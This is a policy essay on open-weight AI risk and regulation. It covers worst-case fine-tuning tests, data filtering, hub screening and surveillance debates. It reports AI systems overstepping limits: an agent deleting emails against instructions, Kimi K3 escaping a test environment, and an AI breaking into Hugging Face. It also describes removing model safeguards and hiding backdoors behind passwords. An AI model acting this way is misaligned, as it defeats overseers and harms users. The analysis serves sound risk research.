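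People can remove trained refusals from an open-weight model cheaply and with little loss of ability. Tse and colleagues point out that once a professional team has stripped the safeguards and uploaded the result, users who could not have done the work themselves can run it. Özcan and colleagues warn that well-meaning users can also weaken safeguards by accident while fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. For example, a clinic that fine-tuned a model on its own reports might never notice that the model's safeguards had weakened.

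The operator then decides which tools to connect. A search engine lets the model read documents that were not in its training data, and command-line access lets it change files and run programs. The original developer may have tested the model with no tools, or with much weaker ones. The developer also cannot see what the finished system does, so if it discovers a flaw, it can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

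| Stage | Closed model on the company's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The company sets the terms of access and can change them later | The developer chooses the data, safeguards, licence and timing |
| Copying | Outsiders do not get the weights unless someone steals them | The developer can remove its own download page but not other people's copies |
| Modification | Customers can use only the fine-tuning service the company offers, if there is one | Anyone with suitable hardware can retrain the model |
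| Connection to tools | The company can limit some tools and block suspicious requests | The operator chooses the tools |
| Use | The company can filter requests, suspend accounts or withdraw the model | The developer can publish advice or a new version |

A company's control over a closed model does not guarantee that the model is safe. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that researchers have weakened refusals in closed models through the fine-tuning services that companies sell. The company can at least inspect the data customers upload and shut the service down.

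### OpenClaw: one person's agent software

OpenClaw shows how much can go wrong at the fourth stage without anyone releasing or altering a model. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025 under another name. The software contains no model weights. It runs on the user's computer and connects a language model of the user's choice, open or closed, to messaging apps, email, files and the command line. Users can ask it by text message to book a flight or clear an inbox. OpenClaw became one of the most popular projects on GitHub within weeks. In February 2026, Steinberger joined OpenAI and announced that a foundation would take over the project.

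Security problems appeared quickly in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Early in 2026, researchers found a flaw (CVE-2026-25253) that let an attacker take over a user's installation if the user clicked on a malicious link. The project released a fix, but each user had to install it. Koi Security, a software-security company, checked 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public directory and found that 341 were malicious, many of them designed to steal passwords. People had installed these add-ons on machines where the agent could already read their email and run commands.

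The software also failed without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who led alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked her agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. It began deleting emails and continued after she messaged it to stop, so she had to run to the computer to end the program. By her account, the agent had lost her instruction when it condensed a long conversation to save space.

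The malicious add-ons were misuse, the flaw was an accident, and the deleted emails were a small loss of control. None of these depended on open weights. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes it worse. OpenClaw is consistent with that view, since an agent can delete the wrong emails whether its model is open or closed. OpenClaw also shows that a rule about weights or training compute can fail to cover widely installed software written by one person.

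### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had mostly tested whether the version they released refused harmful requests, but an attacker can modify a model after its release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how dangerous an attacker could make a model. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, used the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with about 120 billion parameters, shortly before the company planned to release the weights.

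The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and more than a million dollars to spend on GPUs, but could not train such a model from scratch. They played this attacker using OpenAI's reinforcement-learning software. First they made a version that refused almost nothing and did about as well as the original on general tests. Then they trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology with a web browser and the other in computer security with a command line.

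They compared the results with those of three open-weight models and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level in biology. Under OpenAI's internal safety rules, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The extra training considerably improved the model's performance in biology. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four further tests run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than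 DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open-weight model that also had a browser.

Training on 264 computer-security puzzles, in which the model has to break into a program to find hidden text, made little difference. Scores on a separate set of professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model failed every time unless it got hints. The failures usually came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach, which the extra hacking training did not fix.

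Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what people could already do in biology but would not substantially advance it, and OpenAI published the weights. The company was testing a product it wanted to release, so outsiders have reason to examine how it designed the tests. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But the tools were simple, the training sets were small, and nobody tried to put back the biological texts that OpenAI had removed before training, so the tests could have understated the danger. The security results also date from mid-2025, and every developer has been trying to improve the general skills that the models lacked then.

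### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If attackers can easily undo safeguards added after pre-training, developers can try to prevent the model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*, using models they trained from scratch. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a former volunteer collective, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

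Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed in how the team filtered the text. A program first searched every document for terms from a list based on 24,453 papers about sensitive biology and flagged those with two or more. The other documents, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training set. In the strongest version, the team threw out every flagged document. In a milder version, during the last part of training, the team used a small language model to identify the harmless flagged documents and kept those. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

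To measure what the models had learned, the team used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, against 25% for guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also created a second version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge and common sense showed no measurable decline.

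The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted for the full 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, typically fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

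Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 an hour. An attacker could easily pay for ten times as much. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they cover only harmless substitutes for hazardous information. How much data an attacker would need remains unknown. The models were also weak for their size and were not trained as chatbots, so the results may not carry over to a model that people would want to use.

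### Why a filtered model can still use what it reads

A language model can take a fact from its weights or from text it is given. Filtering the training data keeps facts out of the weights, but the model still learns from other text how to read a passage and answer questions about it. If an operator pastes a scientific paper containing a missing fact into the prompt, or gives the model a search tool that fetches the paper, the model can use that fact.

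O'Brien and colleagues confirmed that models trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in the prompt. On 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, these models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking prevented much of this, so filtering and circuit breaking worked better together. However, an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the text got past the defences even when they were combined.

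How much this matters depends on what the user could do without the model. The team wrote the questions so that a non-expert with the summary could answer them easily, so the model did nothing in the test that its user could not have done. The team also argues that if a model can find dangerous information online, so can a person. The experiment cannot show whether filtering would limit a stronger model that could combine 50 difficult papers into a working plan.

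Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It suits weapons-related biology, which consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents. Insults and a willingness to help with crime don't depend on rare facts, and experiments with filtering for them have had mixed results. Even in biology, mild filtering may achieve little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous text and halved several biological datasets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and whose biological data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Discarding half the documents in a dataset doesn't remove a fact that appears in many of them.

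Later work has tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also adjusted the weights at intervals during pre-training to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. They used medical papers as a harmless stand-in for that text. To bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. This is valuable if attackers mainly struggle to get good data, although a billion parameters is very small by current standards. The method makes facts harder to put back into the weights, so it offers no obvious protection against an attacker who supplies a document containing them in the prompt.

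*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Its authors think filtering is safer than relying on today's post-training safeguards, but hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses. They suggest that a company with a closed model could offer a filtered version to the public and a complete one to people it trusts. A developer who publishes weights cannot do this, because everyone gets the same file.

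Computer security is the hardest case for filtering training data, since finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved question, along with whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters and whether a model could work out dangerous abilities from harmless text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies a gap in the evidence on how well all such safeguards work against real attackers.

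### Evo 2 and the viruses it did not see

An academic project had already used filtering in Evo 2, a DNA model that biologists wanted. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research centre in California, built it with university researchers and Nvidia. Evo 2 predicts the next letter in a genetic sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Biologists use it to estimate whether a mutation is likely to cause disease and to design new sequences. The institute published the model's weights, code and training data in February 2025, so Evo 2 is open-source AI in the full sense.

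The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the formula for training compute, this took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost nearly $5 million at $3 per H100-hour. That is far more than an ordinary university group can afford, and Nvidia's participation helps explain how the project could.

The Evo 2 team left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. They kept viruses that infect only bacteria. In their tests the model did poorly on the excluded viruses, as intended. The exclusion also makes the model less useful to people who study these viruses to develop vaccines or treatments.

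In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), James Black and colleagues later tested how well the exclusion held by fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It also gained some ability to recognise mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 evade immunity, though it scored only 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These abilities are far from those needed to design a dangerous virus. Still, O'Brien and colleagues rely on the scarcity of good data to slow an attacker, but scientists share viral genomes in public databases for good reasons. Data exclusion may therefore protect a DNA model less than it protects a language model.

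### How far open models trail closed ones

A developer cannot recall a dangerous open model, so the best time to prepare for one is before it appears. Closed models usually reach a given level of ability first, which provides some warning. Researchers measure the gap by taking the best open-weight model and finding how long ago a closed model first performed as well.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lag at about one year, based on older Epoch AI data. These estimates probably differ partly because they use different models and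 dates, so they do not form a clear trend.

The gap on computer-security tasks has been somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of 6 to 7 months in October 2026, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model on Epoch's own security index.

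A model's general ranking can be misleading about its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Kimi K3 came third among all models in a ranking that Xinhua cited. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart tested it on offensive security tasks. It still did better than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

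Defenders can use closed models to find and repair weaknesses in the months before attackers have an equally good model that nobody monitors. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, mentions that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from public release because of its computer security abilities. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to look for flaws in important software. Z.AI similarly had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then gave other users access through its servers, and released the weights last. Companies that run closed models can also see how people try to misuse them, which gives early warning of how open ones may be misused.

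A delay of a few months is long enough to fix many flaws in a web browser, which updates itself, but much too short to replace old equipment in hospitals or build up vaccine production. The same delay therefore helps less against biological threats. AISI warns that the narrowing gap leaves defenders less time, according to The Decoder. The strongest open models are too large to run at home, so someone with one graphics card has to wait longer than these figures imply, but a criminal group that can rent servers does not.

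### Marginal risk, step by step

Releasing a model that could help someone do harm may not make the world more dangerous, since the person might do just as well with a search engine or an older model. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They borrowed from computer security, where analysts specify an attacker and a target before they judge a defence.

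Their framework has six steps, which the gpt-oss study can illustrate for biology, although Wallace and colleagues did not organise their work this way:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here a novice tries to create a known biological threat with the model's help. The attacker whom Wallace and colleagues simulated was an expert team with a large budget. The two fit together only if such a team shares its modified model with novices.
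2. Establish the existing risk without the new model. The novice could already use textbooks, the internet and open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.
3. Describe the existing defences. Some companies that make DNA to order check customers and sequences, and laboratories control access to dangerous organisms. The gpt-oss study did not test how well these measures work.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. After malicious training, gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model, by margins that ranged from nothing measurable to a few points.
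5. Ask how easily society can defend against the added risk. OpenAI could not withdraw the weights, so any new defence would have to come from elsewhere, such as stricter checks on DNA orders.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The tests were mostly harmless substitutes for the real tasks, some results were noisy, and good answers to questions do not prove success in a laboratory.

The study gives good evidence on the fourth step and discusses the sixth openly. It offers little evidence on the third and fifth, so the case for a small marginal risk depends mostly on comparing test scores. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that existing research was too limited to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. That left confident claims of either danger or safety with little support.

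Small developers benefit when a release is judged by how much it adds to what people can already do. A hobbyist who compresses a public model adds little, except by letting the model run on cheaper machines. Publishing a version without safeguards adds more if no such version exists yet, but very little if there are already a dozen.

### Small risks that add up

The weakness of marginal risk as a test is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose each new open model scores 3 points above the best one already available, and every developer truthfully reports a small increase. After ten releases, people can download a model that scores 30 points higher than the best one available before the first release. If a single release had raised the score by 30 points, the same test might have prevented it.

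Wallace and colleagues recognize this problem in their own method and advise developers to consider absolute risk too, in case small increases add up to a dangerous level in open models. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend that developers regularly review how far abilities have risen across many releases. Zhang adds that people can compare marginal risks only if they agree on the baseline, and often they do not. A developer who counts closed models as already available, on the grounds that attackers can jailbreak them, will find less marginal risk than one who counts only open models.

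Mistakes in this calculation are more serious because developers cannot take back a model they have published, even if they later find that it is dangerous. If they instead wait six months and find that the model is harmless, they lose six months of benefits but can still publish it. The estimate also becomes outdated as people find better ways to use the same weights. Reasoning training and new agent software have made existing models considerably more capable, and developers cannot test a model at release with tools that nobody has written yet.

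Taken alone, this argument would justify withholding almost any model, since nobody can prove that a model will never be dangerous. But withholding weights also makes some people less safe. Tse and colleagues note that some research into how models work inside requires the weights, and that outside researchers can check a developer's claims more thoroughly if they have them. Defenders can run an open model on their own machines, which lets a hospital or bank examine its systems without sending the details to another company. *Deep Ignorance* itself came out of open research, and the team published its filtered models so that others could study them.

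Gomes also argues that restriction can drive people towards less visible alternatives, such as unofficial copies or suppliers in other countries. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips past American export controls, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. Both examples show people getting around restrictions, so his prediction is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Neither example measures what happens when developers stop publishing weights, and the survey was about employees using public AI services, who have little in common with attackers.

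Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers also varies by field. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that it helps attackers more in computer security, at least in the short term, because attackers need to succeed only once while defenders have to protect everything. This is a reason to give defenders a head start when a model would be clearly more capable than anything already public, but it does little to justify restricting the many small and adapted models that add almost nothing to what people can already download.

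The marginal-risk argument also applies to withholding a model, which reduces risk very little if another developer soon releases an equivalent one. If Z.AI, Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes an equally capable model a month later, the first developer's restraint has delayed access to those capabilities by only a month. A university group or a small company can do even less on its own. Cumulative risk comes from the combined decisions of many developers in several countries, and carefully assessing each release does not limit the total.

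## What a regulator can and cannot see

A regulator who wants to limit the combined risk from many developers must first find out who they are and what they are building. AI work leaves traces in sales records, cloud accounts, electricity meters, model hubs and journals. Colleagues may also know about it, as may victims when something goes wrong. Most of these traces are fainter for smaller developers.

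### The signs that AI work leaves

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, so a company that wants to finish in 100 days needs almost 29,000 H100 chips. Few firms make such chips, and a government can question the manufacturers, shippers, lenders and builders involved in an order of that size. Someone who fine-tunes a small model at home needs only one or two gaming cards. Shops sell the same cards to millions of gamers, and a receipt does not show how the buyer will use them.

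A cloud company knows who pays, how many chips each customer holds and for how long. It can recognise a large training run by size alone, since few other customers keep thousands of linked chips busy for months. But size doesn't distinguish a small training run from other work. Training s1, the reasoning model described earlier, took under half an hour on 16 chips, and a film studio or an engineering firm might rent as many for an afternoon. The use of a finished model is even harder to recognise. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that training customers are usually large, identifiable and committed to long jobs, whereas requests to finished models arrive in huge numbers and often come from other programs. A cloud company that checks its customers' identities still doesn't learn what they use the chips for.

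The two kinds of developer differ most in their electricity use. A data centre of the size DeepSeek and Zhipu are planning draws about a gigawatt, so it needs a grid connection, planning permission and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Four gaming cards draw about two kilowatts, roughly as much as a fan heater. The chips that trained s1 used around 6 kilowatt-hours, less than a typical American home uses in a day.

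Uploads and papers can make a small developer easier for a regulator to see than a large one. A hobbyist who publishes an adapter makes the file public under a user name, often with a description, while a company that keeps a model closed uploads nothing. Academics publish because their careers depend on it, whereas companies choose which results to release and may do so months after the work.

Large companies also have staff who can raise concerns. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked in an open letter for the freedom to warn the public about AI risks. Someone working alone has no colleagues to do this. In an open collective, many people know about the work, and much of the discussion may take place on a public chat server, but some members may be known only by a user name.

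Incidents are the one sign that can expose a developer of any size, but regulators see them only after the harm is done. What investigators learn from an incident depends on who holds the records. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its own AI system had broken into Hugging Face's data-processing systems, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia to spend $13 billion on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI ran the system itself, so it had records to examine. In the autumn, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to press reports that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.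 If a hacker runs such a model on a private machine, investigators who identify the model know who published it but still have to find the hacker by other means.

| Sign | A large company | A person with a few graphics cards |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Bulk orders that manufacturers, lenders and customs officials know about | A retail or second-hand purchase like any gamer's |
| Cloud accounts | Long contracts for thousands of linked chips | A few rented hours, or no account at all |
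| Electricity use | A grid connection and a building visible from space | About as much as a household heater |
| Uploads to model hubs | Only the models the company decides to publish | Full access to published files, often under a user name; nothing if the work stays private |
| Papers | Selected results, sometimes late and without key details | Sometimes a blog post or model description; university groups publish much more |
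| Staff who can report concerns | Many people with inside knowledge, though contracts and loyalty may keep them quiet | Usually nobody |
| Incidents | Company records can link an attack to a model and an account | Victims may identify the model but not the operator |

### Why a downloaded model leaves so little trace

Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has about 28 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up 14 gigabytes, so they fit on one high-end gaming card. When a user downloads the file, the hub's server can log the time and internet address. But the model's download counter stood at 7.52 million in late October 2026, so a regulator can learn very little from one more download. The user could also get the file from another website, or from a friend on a memory stick.

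The program then loads the weights into the graphics card and does all its calculations there. Questions and answers stay on the user's disk, and the model works just as well without an internet connection. A company that runs a closed model, by contrast, can connect each question to an account, a payment and a time.

Fine-tuning a model on a home computer adds no record outside that computer. The user puts some example texts in a folder and runs a training program overnight. If the result is an adapter, it may take up only a few hundred megabytes. Police with a warrant could find the files, but they would first need some other reason to suspect the computer's owner.

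Better monitoring by companies that run models does not close this gap. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use and found that major providers already used the basic technology for fifteen of them commercially. The ratings are based on what four vendors offer and assume a cooperative provider and a user of low to medium skill. Ansari treats models run on people's own hardware as a limit on the ratings' coverage. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model, although a platform that hosts the model can still enforce its own.

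### What the House committees could count

The bank break-ins appear in a report published on 20 November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees spent seven months examining American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They concluded that companies across the American economy already use these models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. A business can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from. The chairmen compare this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later had to pay to remove. Inspectors could physically locate that equipment, which is harder to do with a model built into a product.

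OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to different models and bills them for the use, is one of the few public sources of usage figures. According to *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026), 60% of the tokens in American requests through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that relying only on spending data from such routers could "drastically understate" how much Americans use Chinese open-weight models. Uren explains that a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not appear in OpenRouter's billing records.

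OpenRouter's figures omit some use of open-weight models, so the true volume must be higher. Their market share is not necessarily above 60%, however, because customers of closed models can also bypass the router by buying directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they may be more willing than most to try cheap ones. Its records can show a trend among those customers, but not how many people run a model privately or what they do with it.

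The committees learned more by asking companies directly. Airbnb told them that it used Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash, a food-delivery company, said that it had authorised several families of Chinese models. Anysphere disclosed that it had built the main model for its programming tool Cursor on a Moonshot model, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Such requests work when the recipient has an address, lawyers and a reputation to protect, but the committees could not have sent one to a hobbyist they did not know existed.

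They also proposed that companies draw up an AI bill of materials and that the government set a standard for where models come from (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). A bill of materials lists a product's components, so a hospital buying software could find out which model it contained. This would help with companies that keep honest records, but a criminal would not fill in the list, and a hobbyist might not know the full history of a file that several strangers had modified.

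The chairmen want the United States to develop its own open-weight models and to keep Chinese ones out of government work, so they have reason to emphasize how widely Chinese models have spread. Their point about billing data is still sound because it follows from how local software works, and it applies equally to American open-weight models.

### Screening a model hub

Publicly shared models are much easier to find. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models in 2025. Users added about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the hub's autumn report. A repository can hold a model, a dataset or a small application, so that figure is not a count of new models.

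No team of people could study every file, and an automatic test would raise many false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hub has 2 million models and 100 of them are dangerous. A test catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is:

(0.95 × 100) / (0.95 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,999,900) = 95 / 20,094 ≈ 0.5%

The test finds 95 dangerous models and also flags about 20,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 210 is right. Most flags are wrong, even though the test looks accurate, because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by almost 20,000 to one. A hub that deleted everything the test flagged would remove the work of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, and would still miss five dangerous models. If the same 100 dangerous models were among today's 3.2 million, only about one flag in 340 would be right.

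A second check can make the flags far more useful. If an independent test with the same error rates examines only the flagged models, it keeps about 90 of the dangerous ones and 200 of the harmless ones, so nearly one in three of the remaining flags is correct. However, the two tests together miss ten dangerous models, compared with five for the first test alone. The improvement also depends on the second test making different mistakes from the first. A model for hospital virologists might set off both tests because both react to the same vocabulary. If the second test wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless models it examined, about 2,000 would remain and only one flag in 23 would be correct.

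Human reviewers could provide that second check, but if each flagged model took an expert half a day, the first batch would need about 45 years of one person's working time. New uploads would be easier to keep up with. Two million repositories in ten months is about 6,600 a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate would send reviewers about 66 false alarms a day. A hub could also begin with the models capable enough to cause serious harm. If there were 20,000 of these and they included all 100 dangerous ones, the first test would raise only about 200 false alarms. Size alone would be a poor way to choose them, because a tiny adapter can remove the safeguards from a very large model.

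The example assumes that uploaders do not try to hide dangerous models. But someone could train a model to behave well unless the user types a password, or encrypt the file before uploading it. A fixed catch rate is therefore optimistic for the people a regulator most wants to find. Screening is more likely to catch uploaders who are careless or unconcerned.

Some uploaders make no attempt to hide what they have changed. In late October, Hugging Face's list of trending models included a compressed version of an Alibaba image generator with "Uncensored" in its name and 2.18 million downloads, and a version of a DeepSeek model labelled "abliterated", hobbyists' term for a model modified to remove its refusals. A regulator can find such models by searching the site, but would miss a lot of activity by looking only at the original developers' pages. A compressed version of that DeepSeek model,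 from a research group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, had 1.38 million downloads when DeepSeek's original had 117,000.

### Work that is public by choice

Much independent work is open to inspection because its developers want others to use it, check it or credit them for it. The Open Source Initiative, in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, cites a Stanford count of more than 5 million AI-related projects on GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020. Anyone can read the published code and often its history of changes. If the weights are public, a government laboratory can test them without asking the developer, and an outside researcher can repeat the test.

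When a company has not released a model, outsiders depend on what the company decides to tell or show them. For instance, most people know only what Anthropic and its selected partners have reported about Mythos. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Ding and Anderson. Moonshot had published the model's weights, so other laboratories with enough chips could investigate the same behaviour.

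The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues from the history of web software that publishing code lets many people find faults, which makes software more reliable than any single institution could make it in private. OpenClaw partly supports this argument. Koi Security could find the malicious add-ons because the directory was public, but people had already installed some of them by the time it checked. Most projects never attract a security company's attention.

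Reading code is also more informative than reading weights. A programmer can follow what each line of ordinary software does, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights and list everything it might do. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes on his blog that without the training data, nobody can rule out that an open-weight model inserts hidden weaknesses into the code it writes. An open-source model with documented data is easier to check, though outsiders would still need time and computing power.

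Public projects also give a biased picture of independent development. People with nothing to hide publish more readily than people planning a crime, so regulators see a large and mostly harmless part of the field. Penalties for publishing could shrink the visible part, because a hobbyist can avoid them by keeping the model private. Companies can also become harder to inspect. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba introduced the latest Qwen without releasing its weights, after the Chinese government had signalled concern about dangerous capabilities for months.

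### Bostrom's argument for surveillance

A regulator can learn little from these signs about private work on a home computer. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how a society could survive if such work became dangerous enough to destroy it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

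Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that at least a few would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly harmed them too. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

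Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and a large organisation, but physicists could not have known this before they studied the question. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom imagines "easy nukes", a case in which anyone could release nuclear energy with glass, metal and a battery. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 800 such people in the world. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss eight, and punishment after the event would not deter people who were willing to die.

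Bostrom lists four possible remedies: restricting the development of the technology, changing people's motives, preventing almost every attempt through policing, and establishing effective global governance. He doubts that the first two could be enough on their own. If anyone could make the weapon at home, police would have to monitor homes. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. He offers this to illustrate what might be necessary, and discusses its dangers at length.

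Current open-weight models do not closely resemble "easy nukes". OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss found that it added at most a little to what people could already do in biology, and the strongest open models need servers that few people own. Byrnes's prediction that one gaming card could train a superintelligence comes much closer. If he is right, regulators would have to watch millions of ordinary computers. They could not focus only on people with destructive motives, because a well-meaning hobbyist might also lose control of the system.

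The privacy objection is that surveillance of this kind would record everyone's family life, illnesses and political conversations to find a very small number of people. Watching AI use is intrusive even without cameras, since people ask models about their health, debts and marriages. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects privacy more directly than monitoring training runs. Bostrom suggests partial protections, such as software that blurs images before an officer sees them, but somebody would still control the recordings and the rules for viewing them.

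A government able to detect every secret weapon workshop could also detect every opposition meeting. Bostrom accepts this, and warns that building such a surveillance system is risky even if the government has no intention of misusing it, because a later one might. A tyranny that could find all its opponents might last a very long time, so surveillance could replace one catastrophe with another. People who think a black ball is likely may accept that risk, but those who think it unlikely, or who expect defences to keep up with new weapons, have much less reason to.

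Feasibility is a problem too, partly because of false alarms. If software watched 8 billion people and wrongly flagged one in a million each day, officers would have to check 8,000 innocent people daily, which a worldwide service could manage. At the 1% rate in the screening example, they would have to check 80 million. Nobody has shown that software can reach the lower rate for rare and deliberately hidden behaviour. Every country would also have to take part, and governments might exempt their own laboratories. Ansari found no method of monitoring models in use that was adequate against a highly capable state.

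A camera might recognise somebody assembling a bomb, but a person training a dangerous AI model looks like anyone else at a computer. Monitoring would have to run inside the machines, and people already own a vast number of graphics cards without such a mechanism. For systems that still need thousands of data-centre chips, governments have the less intrusive option of tracking the chips and the buildings that hold them.

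## Rules on computing power

A government can track AI chips more easily than data, code or skilled people. In 2018, Tim Hwang outlined what this might mean for policy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a detailed case for regulating AI through its hardware.

### Why chips attract regulators

Large-scale computing power is detectable because thousands of chips need a building with a heavy power supply and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres in the size class used to train GPT-4. Computing power is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can do that with a published method, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict access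 to the encryption algorithm RSA.

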